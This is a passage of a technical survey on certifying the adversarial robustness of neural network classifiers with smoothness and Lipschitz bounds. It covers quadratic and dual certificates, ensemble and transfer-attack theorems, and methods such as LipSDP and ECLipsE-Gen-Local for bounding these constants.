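For a β-smooth margin, the lower bound comes from the gradient at the input. Moving from x to x + δ in a straight line, the margin changes by

m(x + δ) − m(x) = g·δ + ∫₀¹ (∇m(x + tδ) − g)·δ dt.

The term g·δ is the change that the tangent plane predicts, and it is at least −‖g‖·‖δ‖. The integral is the error of that prediction. At the fraction t of the way, the gradient differs from g by at most βt‖δ‖, so the integrand is at least −βt‖δ‖². Since t averages ½ over the walk, the integral is at least −β‖δ‖²/2. For any perturbation of size r, therefore,

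m(x + δ) ≥ m − ‖g‖r − βr²/2,

where m on the right is the margin at the input. The right-hand side falls as r grows, and the prediction is safe until it reaches zero. Solving the quadratic equation gives the certified radius:

r = (√(‖g‖² + 2βm) − ‖g‖) / β.

With several competing classes, one computes this radius for each margin, using that margin's own gradient and β, and takes the smallest. Entesari and colleagues prove the formula for every ℓₚ norm. They also allow β to be anchored at x, meaning that it bounds only how the gradient at other points differs from the gradient at x, because the proof uses no other comparison.

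If β holds only within a ball of radius R, the formula needs the same cap as a local Lipschitz constant. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, write the two-class certificate in that form:

r = max over R > 0 of min { R, m / (‖g‖ + β(R)·R/2) },

where β(R) is the largest size of the second derivative within distance R of x. The denominator ‖g‖ + β(R)·R/2 bounds the average steepness of the walk, and so it also bounds the anchored Lipschitz constant. With a global β, the best R is exactly the solution of the quadratic equation. The version of Mustafa and colleagues can certify more when the sharpest curvature lies far from the input.

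In the worked example, m = 1.985, ‖g‖ = 1.151 and β = 1.540 give a certified radius of 1.024. The global Lipschitz constant gives 0.888, and the true distance is 1.118. A local β does not help, because tanh has its greatest curvature at 0.658, only 0.342 from the input's first coordinate. Anchoring β at the input lowers it to 1.466 and raises the radius to 1.038. For the max norm, the same formula gives 0.784, the Lipschitz constant gives 0.662, and the true distance is 0.836.

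No larger Euclidean radius can be certified from the margin, gradient norm and β alone, because the function m + g·δ − β‖δ‖²/2 has the same three values and reaches zero at the certified radius in the direction of −g. For the margin 1 − x², which has no global Lipschitz constant, the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary at every correctly classified input. At x = 0.5, for example, m = 0.75, ‖g‖ = 1 and β = 2, so r = (√4 − 1)/2 = 0.5, and the boundary is at x = 1.

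Only downward curvature can reduce the certified radius, so the proof needs β to bound just the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue of ∇²m. If the margin is convex, β can be zero and the radius is m/‖g‖.

### Small and large curvature

The radius can also be written as

r = 2m / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2βm)),

which makes its limits easy to see. As β shrinks to zero, r approaches m/‖g‖, the exact distance for a linear margin. As β grows, the term 2βm dominates and r approaches √(2m/β). In that range, doubling the radius takes a β four times smaller or a margin four times larger.

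A single number determines where between these limits an input lies:

κ = βm / ‖g‖².

If the margin were linear, it would reach zero at the distance m/‖g‖. Over that distance the gradient can change by up to βm/‖g‖, which is κ times ‖g‖. So κ compares the possible change in the gradient with the gradient itself. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves κ unchanged, and so does measuring the inputs in different units. In terms of κ, the certificate is

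r = (m/‖g‖) × (√(1 + 2κ) − 1)/κ.

| κ | Certified radius as a share of m/‖g‖ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.954 |
| 1 | 0.732 |
| 10 | 0.358 |

In the worked example κ = 2.31, so the certificate keeps 59% of the unsound estimate of 1.725.

A large κ shows that the tangent plane estimates the distance to the boundary poorly, but it does not imply a small certified radius. At the input (3, 3) in the worked example, both tanh curves are nearly flat, so the gradient norm is 0.022 and κ is about 9,400. The tangent-plane estimate m/‖g‖ is 135, while the boundary is about 3.55 away. The quadratic certificate still gives 1.955, above the 1.335 from the global Lipschitz constant, because the margin steepens only gradually.

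### Comparing and combining L and beta

Smoothness does not always certify more than a Lipschitz constant. Let r₀ = m/L be the Lipschitz radius. Entesari and colleagues prove that the quadratic certificate is at least as large if

β ≤ 2(m − ‖g‖r₀) / r₀².

The condition simply requires the quadratic lower bound to be non-negative at r₀. With several classes, r₀ is the smallest Lipschitz radius, and the condition must hold for every rival. For a single rival, substituting m/L for r₀ turns it into

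β ≤ 2L(L − ‖g‖) / m.

The threshold on β depends most on the gap between L and ‖g‖. If the margin is steepest at the input, L equals ‖g‖ and no positive β can improve on m/L. If the input lies in a flat part of a function that is steep elsewhere, the threshold is high. For a given gradient, a larger margin lowers the threshold, because the quadratic bound allows the margin to fall faster as distance from the input grows, while the Lipschitz bound limits the rate to L.

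In the worked example, the threshold for the global Lipschitz constant is 2.445, and β = 1.540 is well below it, so the quadratic certificate gives the larger radius. The anchored constant of 1.884 lowers the threshold to 1.39, which is below β, and the quadratic certificate then gives a radius of 1.024, compared with 1.054 for the Lipschitz certificate. The anchored constant is harder to obtain, so the two certificates in this second comparison require different amounts of work.

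There is no need to choose if both constants are known. At distance t from the input, the gradient norm is at most ‖g‖ + βt and also at most L. The two limits meet at t = (L − ‖g‖)/β. Up to that distance the quadratic bound applies, and beyond it the margin falls no faster than L per unit of distance. If the quadratic bound reaches zero first, the quadratic certificate stands. Otherwise, the combined radius is

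r = m/L + (L − ‖g‖)² / (2βL).

The last term is the radius added to the Lipschitz certificate because the margin falls more slowly at first. In the worked example, the two limits on the rate of decrease meet at a distance of 0.705, where the margin has lost at most 1.194. Losing the remaining 0.791 at the full rate of 2.236 takes at least another 0.354. The combined radius is 1.059, which is 5% short of the true distance and slightly larger than the radius from the anchored Lipschitz constant.

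### Proving that an attack exists

A β-smooth margin cannot rise far above its tangent plane either. Entesari and colleagues use this to prove that a successful attack exists within a stated distance, without running the network on a single altered input. If we move a distance t in the direction in which the tangent plane falls fastest, the margin is at most

m − ‖g‖t + βt²/2.

This upper bound reaches zero only if ‖g‖² ≥ 2βm, or κ ≤ ½. It first does so at

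t = (‖g‖ − √(‖g‖² − 2βm)) / β.

The decision boundary is then no farther away than t. With several rivals, the bound is the smallest t among those that meet the condition. For the max norm, the signs of the gradient's components give the direction, so the formula guarantees that a single fast gradient sign step of size t will bring the margin to zero or below.

The attack distance is m/‖g‖ when κ is zero and rises to 2m/‖g‖ when κ is ½. At κ = 0.1, the attack distance is 1.056 times m/‖g‖ and the certified radius is 0.954 times m/‖g‖, so the distance to the boundary is known to within about 10%. Above κ = ½ there is no attack certificate, because the curvature could turn the margin upward before it reaches zero. In that case, the margin, gradient and β are not enough to determine whether the input is safe.

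The input (1, 0.5) in the worked example, with κ = 2.31, is such a case. The input (0.2, 0.1) is closer to the boundary and has κ = 0.163, a certified radius of 0.213, a true distance of 0.224 and an attack distance of 0.251. The method is best suited to inputs near the boundary, because κ shrinks with the margin as long as the gradient does not vanish. On one CIFAR-10 network, Entesari and colleagues obtained attack certificates for 808 test images.

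### The dual certificate

The quadratic certificate uses the gradient only at the input. Singla and Feizi use β differently, to make a search for the nearest boundary point reliable. The search is for Euclidean perturbations and one rival at a time. It looks for the point y that minimizes ½‖y − x‖² subject to m(y) = 0. That constraint makes the problem hard, so they replace it with a penalty and compute

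d(η) = min over all y of ½‖y − x‖² + η·m(y)

for some number η, known as a multiplier. This is the dual of the original problem.

For every η, d(η) is a lower bound on half the squared distance to the boundary. At the nearest boundary point the margin is zero, so the penalty is zero and the expression being minimized equals half the squared distance. Its minimum over all y, which is d(η), cannot be larger than that. Any η for which d(η) is positive therefore certifies the radius √(2d(η)), and the η that maximizes d(η) gives the largest such radius.

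This is useful only if the minimum over y can be found, which β guarantees for small enough η. The second derivative of the expression is I + η∇²m, where I is the identity matrix. For positive η its eigenvalues are at least 1 − ηβ, so the expression is convex when η ≤ 1/β, and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Singla and Feizi use separate bounds on the lowest and highest eigenvalues of ∇²m, which can widen the permitted range of η, though an input with a positive margin needs only the bound on the lowest.

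The minimizing y can also show that the certificate is exact. If y lies on the boundary, d(η) equals ½‖y − x‖², so the lower bound equals the distance to an actual boundary point, and no other boundary point can be closer. In the worked example, η = 0.5 is below 1/β = 0.650. With this η, the gradient of the expression at the origin is (0, 0) − (1, 0.5) + 0.5 × (2, 1) = (0, 0), so the origin is the minimizer. Its margin is zero, so it lies on the boundary, and the dual certificate is 1.118, the true distance. The quadratic formula gave 1.024 with the same β.

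The dual value never certifies a smaller radius than the quadratic formula with the same β. If we replace the margin by its quadratic lower bound m − ‖g‖r − βr²/2 and set η = r/(‖g‖ + βr), where r is the quadratic certificate, the minimum is r²/2. The real margin is never below that bound, so the real d(η) is at least r²/2.

Singla and Feizi's algorithm takes more computation than the closed formula. It tries up to 30 values of η and takes up to 20 gradient steps for each, whereas the formula needs one gradient. The proof assumes that the search reaches its minimum. A search that stops early returns a value above d(η), which would overstate the radius. When η is below 1/β, the error is at most the squared norm of the remaining gradient divided by 2(1 − ηβ), so an implementation can subtract this bound from the returned value.

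The same idea finds the worst perturbation within a given radius ρ. In this case the penalty is on the distance, and one minimizes m(y) + (η/2)(‖y − x‖² − ρ²) over y, which is convex when η ≥ β. If the minimizer is at distance exactly ρ from x, no perturbation of size ρ or smaller gives a lower margin.

Singla and Feizi contrast these exact answers with ReLU networks, for which even checking that a given perturbation is the worst one is computationally intractable in general. The answers are exact only for inputs that pass the exactness test, and how many pass depends on β. In their two-layer sigmoid networks for MNIST, the share of inputs for which the search found the nearest boundary point rose from 2% to 44% when training penalized curvature. Switching to a smooth activation is not enough by itself, because a softplus network with a very large b is almost a ReLU network. The permitted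 range of η, which ends at 1/β, shrinks towards zero as b grows.

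## Theorems that assume beta-smoothness: ensembles, transferred attacks and robust training

The quadratic certificate requires a numerical value for β. Several other theorems simply assume that a network is β-smooth and derive consequences from that, without establishing whether any particular network meets the assumption.

### Conditions for an averaged ensemble

An ensemble combines several networks, known as base models, into one classifier. In *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) studied when an ensemble is provably more robust than its base models. Their main case is the weighted ensemble, which averages the models' scores and predicts the class with the highest average. They assume that every score of every base model is β-smooth in the Euclidean norm.

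For one rival class, let m be the averaged margin at the input and g its gradient, which is the average of the base models' margin gradients. Each margin is the difference of two β-smooth scores, so it is 2β-smooth, and so is the average. Putting 2β in place of β in the quadratic bound cancels the factor of ½, which gives

m − ‖g‖r − βr² ≤ lowest margin within distance r ≤ m − ‖g‖r + βr².

If the left-hand side is not negative, the prediction holds throughout the ball. Dividing by r turns this into a sufficient condition for robustness:

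‖g‖ ≤ m/r − βr.

The right-hand side bounds the margin after a step of length r straight against the gradient. A robust ensemble must have a non-negative margin there too, which gives a necessary condition:

‖g‖ ≤ m/r + βr.

Each condition has to hold for every rival class. In discussing the theorem, Yang and colleagues mistakenly apply the sufficient condition only to the rival for which it is easiest to meet. An ensemble that is far from confusing a cat with a lorry can still be close to confusing it with a dog.

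The two thresholds for ‖g‖ are 2βr apart. As r shrinks, this gap closes while m/r grows, so the conditions almost coincide at small radii. They are identical only if β is zero, meaning the models are linear. Yang and colleagues' description of diverse gradients and large margins as "sufficient and necessary" for certified robustness is therefore only approximately true, because an ensemble that falls between the thresholds may or may not be robust. Diversity is not strictly necessary either, because identical models with small gradients meet the sufficient condition.

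### Two models with different gradients

If two equally weighted models each have a margin of 1, a gradient norm of 2 and a margin smoothness of 0.5 (so β is 0.25 for each score), their averaged margin is always 1, but the norm of their averaged gradient depends on the angle between the two gradients.

| Angle between gradients | Norm of averaged gradient | Certified radius | Boundary no farther than |
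|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (aligned) | 2 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 90° (perpendicular) | 1.41 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 120° | 1 | 0.83 | 2 |

Each model alone certifies a radius of 0.47, and averaging two models with aligned gradients does not increase it. When the gradients are 120° apart, they partly cancel and the certified radius is 75% larger. The undecided range also widens, because the outcome depends more on the unknown curvature when the gradient is smaller.

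The last column applies the necessary condition at small radii, where it is informative. At r = 10 the condition allows gradient norms up to 2.6, so even the aligned pair satisfies it, although that pair's boundary is at most 0.54 away.

Diversity helps less as β grows. If the margin smoothness were 50 instead of 0.5, the certified radius would be 0.164 with aligned gradients and 0.181 with gradients at 120°, a gain of only 10%.

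Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this comparison. If two base models are robust at radius r and β is small enough, their ensemble is robust at a larger radius unless the gradients are nearly aligned. For perpendicular gradients, equal margins and equal weights, their formula guarantees an improvement if βr² is below about 17% of the margin. They also show that if two ensembles each meet the sufficient condition at r and their averaged gradients point in different directions, merging them certifies a larger radius, though the result does not cover adding a weaker model.

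A max-margin ensemble instead uses the prediction of the base model with the largest gap between its top two class scores. The conditions are similar, but the proof covers only two base models. The necessary condition also assumes that both models rank the true class first or second throughout the ball.

### Attacks that transfer between models

An adversarial example made against one network often fools another, and an ensemble gains little from extra models if the same perturbation fools them all. *TRS* (2021), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, uses β to bound how often adversarial examples transfer between models. Here β limits how fast the gradient of each model's loss changes with the input, rather than the gradient of a score or margin.

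Suppose an attacker wants two models to output the same wrong label, the target, and may change the input by up to ε in the Euclidean norm. Let B be the largest gradient norm of either loss, and S the largest cosine similarity between the two models' loss gradients (1 if they are aligned, 0 if perpendicular). The probability that both models classify the original correctly and both output the target after the attack is at most

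(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²),

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on unaltered data and ℓ is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the target label. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive.

The proof uses the fact that one perturbation cannot align closely with two very different gradients. On at least one model, the perturbation therefore raises the true label's loss by at most εB√((1 + S)/2) + βε²/2. It lowers the target label's loss on the same model by at most εB + βε²/2. For that model to predict the target label, the true label's loss before the attack must have been at least as large as the denominator. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a value D with probability at most its average divided by D. Applying this to each model and adding the results gives the bound.

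For example, suppose both average losses are 0.05, with ℓ = 3, ε = 0.5 and B = 2. If β is 1, the bound on transfer is 9.6% for perpendicular gradients and 13.3% for aligned ones. If β is 4, the bound for perpendicular gradients rises to 34%. For aligned gradients the denominator is then zero, so the theorem gives no bound.

The stated theorem takes the minimum ℓ over all possible inputs, including genuine images of the target class. A good model has almost no loss on the target label for those images, so the denominator would be negative. The proof still works if the minimum is only over inputs that both models correctly assign to other classes, and the bound is useful only in that form.

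*TRS* also gives a lower bound on transfer. For an attack that always succeeds on the first model, it is

1 − (η₁ + η₂) − (ε + c₁)/(ε + c₂) − ε√(2 − 2S′)/(ε + c₂),

where η₁ and η₂ are the models' error rates and S′ is the smallest cosine similarity between their gradients. To find c₁ and c₂, one takes the lowest loss of any label after the attack, subtracts the target label's loss before it, and divides by the gradient norm. For c₁, one adds βε²/2 before dividing and takes the maximum over inputs. For c₂, one subtracts βε²/2 and takes the minimum.

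This bound is weak. If the two models are identical, any attack that fools one also fools the other, but c₁ is at least c₂, so the bound is zero or less. It can be positive only if the second model is easier to attack than the first.

### Training for low transfer

The researchers turned these bounds into a training method, also named TRS, which penalizes similarity between the models' loss gradients. They found β hard to penalize directly, so they instead penalized the largest loss gradient they could find near each training image. This limits a Lipschitz constant but does not necessarily limit β.

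On CIFAR-10, they tested ensembles with a 50-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.01. The table gives the ensembles' accuracy under this attack. DVERGE, the strongest competing method, trains each model on features that mislead the others.

| Training method | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Penalty on gradient similarity only | 0.0% |
| Similarity penalty, plus gradient size at the training images | 15.7% |
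| DVERGE | 37.1% |
| TRS: similarity penalty, plus largest gradient found nearby | 50.5% |

The first row supports the claim that dissimilar gradients at the training images are not enough. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of β, because small gradients can improve robustness by themselves, and none of the experiments checked β. TRS did worse than DVERGE against the one-step fast gradient sign method with changes of 0.02, at 44.2% compared with 63.8%. These figures measure resistance to particular attacks and do not certify robustness.

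### A guarantee for shifted data

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses smoothness to bound a classifier's average loss when an adversary can shift the data distribution. The adversary can move inputs as long as the average cost is at most ρ. If the cost is half the squared distance, moving every input by a distance d has the same average cost as moving 1% of them by 10d. The guarantee therefore does not certify any individual prediction.

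For a loss ℓ(x) with the labels held fixed, the worst average loss within the budget equals

the minimum over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + the average of φ_γ(x) },

where φ_γ(x) = max over y of { ℓ(y) − (γ/2)‖y − x‖² }.

The number γ sets the penalty for moving an input. Any γ gives a valid upper bound on the worst average loss, provided one can compute φ_γ. If the loss is β-smooth in the input and γ exceeds β, the expression maximized in φ_γ has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. The reasoning is the same as in Singla and Feizi's dual certificate.

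The equation holds for any continuous loss. If the assumed β is too low, however, the search may stop at a local maximum below the global one, and the computed bound may be smaller than the true worst-case loss. A high β forces γ to be high, so the term γρ grows quickly with the budget and the bound is tight only for small shifts. Sinha and colleagues therefore offer their method for small to moderate amounts of robustness.

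They report that training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, and that the method matches or outperforms heuristic defences against imperceptible changes. To check the smoothness condition, they suggest computing second derivatives at each training example, and they describe this check as approximate. It does not cover the inputs between those examples, and it would miss the points where a ReLU network's gradient jumps.

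### Constants that are unavailable or infinite

Tsuzuku and colleagues objected that the smoothness constants this method requires are "usually unavailable or infinite", and used a bound on the Lipschitz constant instead. The smoothness constant is infinite for ReLU networks. For other networks it may be finite but unavailable, because nobody has proved a value for it.

Sinha and colleagues had already recommended replacing ReLUs with sigmoids or exponential linear units. Smooth activations make β finite, which resolves half of the objection, but β may still be unknown or large.

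Yang and colleagues largely accept the objection. They write that neural networks are typically non-smooth or have only coarse smoothness bounds, and that their ensemble theorem would then certify a radius close to zero. To fix this, they add noise, which makes the averaged scores smooth, as in Singla and Feizi's bound. They prove that class probabilities averaged over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ are β-smooth with β = 2/σ².

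This β is known, but it is too large for the theorem to certify the reported radii. A margin between probabilities cannot exceed 1, so even with a zero gradient the sufficient condition certifies a radius of at most √(1/β), or about 0.71σ. The largest σ in the experiments was 1, which limits the certified radius to about 0.71. The theorem also requires an accurate gradient of the averaged probabilities, and the number of noisy samples needed to estimate that gradient grows in proportion to the number of input values.

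They therefore certified their ensembles by randomized smoothing, computing each radius with 99.9% confidence from the winning class's share of the vote over 100,000 noisy copies of the input. They used the ensemble theorem only to guide their training method, Diversity-Regularized Training (DRT). For each pair of models that both classify a noisy image correctly, DRT penalizes the norm of the sum of their margin gradients and rewards large margins.

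With three base models on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1.5 was as follows.

| Training of the base models | One model | Average of three | Average of three with DRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 13.6% | 15.9% | 24.9% |
| Noisy images and adversarial training | 21.9% | 24.2% | 30.3% |

Averaging alone added about 2 percentage points, and DRT added another 6 to 9. On ImageNet, with base models trained on noisy images, DRT raised the averaged ensemble's certified accuracy from 14.4% to 18.4% at radius 3.0 but lowered it from 58.2% to 52.2% at radius zero.

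This trade-off is harder to see in the MNIST results, because Yang and colleagues list the best figure at each radius, even when the figures come from ensembles trained with different settings. For max-margin ensembles trained on noisy images, DRT raised certified accuracy at radius 2.5 from 12.7% to 29.1%. The same row lists 99.5% at radius zero, but the ensemble that reached 29.1% at radius 2.5 had 91.3% at radius zero.

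None of these radii depends on β, so the experiments do not test the smoothness assumption. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2022) explains the benefit of ensembles without assuming smoothness. The averaged prediction of several models varies less across noisy copies of an image, which can raise the winning class's share of the vote and therefore the certified radius.

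## Proving upper bounds on the constants of a given network

For a trained network, software can compute provable upper bounds on L and β. A certificate that uses these bounds is still sound, because overestimating a constant only shrinks the certified radius. Methods differ in how much they shrink the radius and how large a network they can handle.

### Multiplying the spectral norms of the layers

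A feed-forward network alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix W and add a fixed vector, with activation functions. A linear layer stretches the difference between two inputs by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖₂, and ReLU and tanh never stretch it. The constants of successive steps multiply, so a network with K linear layers has

L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_K‖₂.

Entesari and colleagues trace this bound, the product of the layers' spectral norms, to the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues and note that it is loose. Suppose a network has two inputs, two ReLU units and two outputs, where W₁ multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 0.5, and W₂ multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 4. Each matrix has a spectral norm of 4, so the bound is 16. But the network outputs (2·ReLU(x₁), 2·ReLU(x₂)), so its Lipschitz constant is 2.

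The product is eight times too large because it multiplies the largest stretch of each matrix as if both occurred in the same direction, but W₂ shrinks the direction that W₁ stretches most. The error compounds with depth. If six layers alternate in this way, the product is 4,096 and the true constant is 8.

Activation functions add a second source of error. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has two hidden units and outputs x everywhere, so L = 1. Its two weight vectors each have length √2, so multiplying their lengths gives an upper bound of 2. That value would be correct if both units could be active together, but at most one is active for any x.

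### Measuring a single layer

The product of spectral norms is a sound upper bound only if none of the norms is underestimated. For a dense layer, which connects every input to every output, programs use power iteration. They repeatedly multiply a vector by the weight matrix W and then by its transpose, until the vector lines up with the direction that W stretches most. The estimate approaches ‖W‖₂ from below, so stopping too early gives a value that is too small.

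Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image, are harder to bound because their matrices are so large. The matrix for a typical first layer for ImageNet has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns. Many programs therefore rearrange the filter's weights into a small matrix and compute its spectral norm instead. Singla and Feizi (2019) proved in *Fantastic Four* that this norm must be multiplied by √(hw) to give a sound bound, where h and w are the filter's height and width. They proved the same for three other arrangements of the weights, and they use the smallest of the four bounds.

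For ResNet-18, an image network trained on ImageNet, the bound on the first layer was 28.89, compared with an exact norm of 15.92. In the other 16 layers listed, it exceeded the exact norm by 2% to 55%. The bound took about 0.03 seconds per layer to compute, while the two exact methods took up to 1 and 16 seconds. The uncorrected shortcut, which omits the factor √(hw), is unsafe because it underestimates the norm of every listed layer. For the first layer, it gives 4.13, about a quarter of the exact norm.

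Programming errors can also make a bound unsound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses Dafny, a programming language with a proof checker, to verify the program that computes a Lipschitz bound for each margin.

### Exact computation

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gradient at an input depends on which hidden units are active. The n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity, and finding the largest gradient means searching among the patterns that inputs can produce. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) cites this result before turning to the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

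The problem is still hard when restricted to a ball. Jordan and Dimakis compute the local constant of a ReLU network with a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables, here the states of the units, can only be on or off. If the solver finishes, it returns the exact constant, but the number of combinations can double with each unit that is on for some inputs in the ball and off for others.

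Even partial searches over these patterns become slow. SeqLip, Virmaux and Scaman's upper bound, searches the patterns of one layer at a time. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) ran it on random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers. It finished in under 3 seconds on networks with 10 neurons per layer, but did not finish within 10 minutes at any depth on those with 20.

### Semidefinite programming

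LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids the search by replacing each activation function with an inequality. Suppose two network inputs differ by Δx. At some hidden unit, the values entering the activation function then differ by Δz, and the values leaving it differ by Δa. The slope of ReLU or tanh is always between 0 and 1, so Δa lies between 0 and Δz, which means that

Δa² − Δa·Δz ≤ 0.

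LipSDP multiplies this inequality for each unit i by a number λᵢ ≥ 0 and adds the results. It then looks for the largest F for which

‖Δx‖² − F‖Δf‖² + Σ λᵢ(Δaᵢ² − Δaᵢ·Δzᵢ) ≥ 0

holds for all possible differences, where Δf is the difference between the outputs. In the real network the sum over units is never positive, so ‖Δx‖² must be at least F‖Δf‖², and therefore L ≤ 1/√F. The left-hand side is a quadratic expression. It is non-negative everywhere exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and maximizing F under such a condition is a semidefinite program, for which standard solvers exist.

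On the misaligned pair of layers above, LipSDP returns 2, the true constant. A cheaper version uses the same λ for every unit in a layer and returns 8.125. Entesari and colleagues use a cheaper method still, which needs only matrix norms. It splits each activation into a straight line of slope ½ and a remainder whose slope lies between −½ and ½. For two layers this gives

L ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖₂ + ½‖W₂‖₂‖W₁‖₂,

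or 1 + 8 = 9 for the misaligned pair. None of these methods improves on the product for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). They allow both units to have slope 1 at once, so they all return 2.

LipSDP's weakness is its running time. Xu and Sivaranjani describe this as exponential in depth, but their own timings grow more slowly, roughly with the cube of the depth. With 60 neurons per layer, LipSDP took 3.8 seconds for 5 layers, 28 for 10 and 417 for 25. It still exceeded their one-hour limit on networks of 30 layers or more. They split those networks into blocks of 10 layers and multiplied the blocks' Lipschitz constants, which brings back some of the error of the product bound.

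ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, shrink the problem during training by projecting each layer's matrix condition onto a random low-dimensional subspace. They report results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A matrix can meet such a condition within a subspace and violate it outside, so the projected condition does not by itself prove a bound for the whole network.

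### Bound propagation over a ball

A certificate for one input needs a constant only for the ball around that input, where many units may have a fixed slope. Bound propagation starts from the range of each input coordinate over the ball and computes, layer by layer, a range for the value entering each unit. These ranges are a relaxation. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a relaxation must include every activation that an input in the ball produces, but it may also include others.

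A ReLU has slope 1 if its input range is entirely positive and slope 0 if it is entirely negative. If the range includes zero, either slope is possible. Combining these slopes with the weights gives a range for each component of the gradient, and the largest dual norm of any gradient within those ranges is an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant.

For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on the ball of radius 0.5 around x = 1, the first unit is always on and the second is always off, so the method returns the exact constant, 1. On the ball of radius 2, x runs from −1 to 3, each unit is on for some inputs and off for others, and the bound rises to 2. Splitting this ball at x = 0 fixes the state of both units on each side, and the larger of the two bounds is again 1. Branch-and-bound software makes such splits automatically but has to solve more subproblems as a result.

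Fast-Lip and RecurJac, two early methods, bound the gradient in a single pass through the layers. According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), later methods that add branch-and-bound give bounds nearly as tight as those from mixed-integer programs and handle larger models.

### Solving one layer at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE-Gen-Local combines semidefinite programming with local ranges. It replaces LipSDP's single large matrix condition with a chain of small ones, each covering two neighbouring layers, and uses a matrix to carry forward the result from earlier layers. At each layer, it first computes a Lipschitz constant for the input to each unit. Multiplying this constant by the radius of the ball bounds how far that input can move, which gives a range for the unit's slope. Narrower slope ranges can lower but never raise the best bound that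 the large condition allows.

The method comes in three versions. The most accurate has a separate λ for every unit, the second has one λ per layer, and the third uses a closed formula and needs no solver. With slopes between 0 and 1, the three versions give bounds of 2, 8.125 and 11.4, respectively, for the misaligned pair.

The table compares them with LipSDP on two random ReLU networks with 60 neurons per layer. The local bounds cover a ball of radius 1, and the others cover all inputs.

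| Method | Bound, 15 layers | Time | Bound, 25 layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 4,524 | – | 106,596 | – |
| LipSDP, one λ per unit | 16.2 | 101 s | 7.95 | 417 s |
| LipSDP, one λ per layer | 34.6 | 44 s | 30.6 | 186 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, one λ per unit | 28.3 | 41 s | 0.002 | 36 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, one λ per layer | 35.0 | 16 s | 26.9 | 34 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, closed formula | 121 | 0.2 s | 206 | 0.3 s |

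A network's local constant cannot exceed its global constant, but in 11 of the 20 small networks that Xu and Sivaranjani tested, even the most accurate version of ECLipsE-Gen-Local gave a larger local bound than LipSDP's global bound. This can happen because ECLipsE-Gen-Local fixes each layer's λs before moving to the next layer, while LipSDP chooses them all together. In the other nine networks, the benefit of local information outweighed this disadvantage. Both bounds are sound inside the ball, so anyone who computes both can use the smaller.

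The advantage grows as the ball shrinks. For a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product of spectral norms was about 3 × 10¹⁰. The gradient norm at the centre of the ball, a lower bound on the local constant, was 0.0015. As the radius fell from 5 to 1/3125, the bounds from the two more accurate versions approached this value, dropping sharply at a radius of 1/25 for one and 1/125 for the other.

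The largest networks in these tests have 70 layers of 120 neurons. For one of them, the most accurate version took 24 minutes on a laptop, and LipSDP took 27 minutes when split into blocks and run on three processors in parallel. On a much smaller MNIST network with three hidden layers, the local bounds certified an average radius 6.14 times larger than the product did.

These last two tests use ELU activations, and the paper's shortcuts for ELU and tanh are wrong. Its general rule, which takes the smallest and largest slope over a unit's range, is correct. The tanh shortcut takes the largest slope from the end of the range nearer to zero. For a range from −1 to 2 this gives 0.42, although the slope at zero is 1. The ELU shortcut ignores that the slope falls towards zero as the input becomes more negative. A program that uses either shortcut can return a constant smaller than the true one.

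### How beta builds up from layer to layer

A similar composition rule gives an upper bound on β. If a network applies g and then f, the chain rule makes its derivative the derivative of f at g(x) times the derivative of g at x. Moving x changes both factors. The derivative of g changes by at most β_g per unit of distance, and f multiplies that change by at most L_f. The point g(x) moves up to L_g times as far as x, so the derivative of f changes by at most β_f·L_g, and the derivative of g multiplies this by up to L_g again. For Euclidean perturbations, Entesari and colleagues prove that

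β of the composition ≤ β_g·L_f + β_f·L_g².

In other norms, two different Lipschitz constants of g take the place of the square.

Take g(x) = tanh(3x) and f(z) = 2 tanh(z). Since tanh has a largest slope of 1 and a largest second derivative of 0.770, the constants are

- L_g = 3 and β_g = 9 × 0.770 = 6.93
- L_f = 2 and β_f = 2 × 0.770 = 1.54.

The rule gives β ≤ 6.93 × 2 + 1.54 × 9 = 27.7. The true value is about 18.7, so the bound is 49% too high. The error arises because the two curvature terms reach their largest values at different inputs, but the rule adds those largest values together. The product rule for L is exact here, because both functions are steepest at x = 0, where the composition has a slope of 6.

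For a deep network, one applies the rule repeatedly. The β of a single layer σ(Wx) is at most the largest second derivative of the activation σ times ‖W‖₂ times the length of the longest row of W. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, all the factors L_f and L_g² are at most 1, and the bound becomes a plain sum:

β ≤ β₁ + β₂ + … + β_K.

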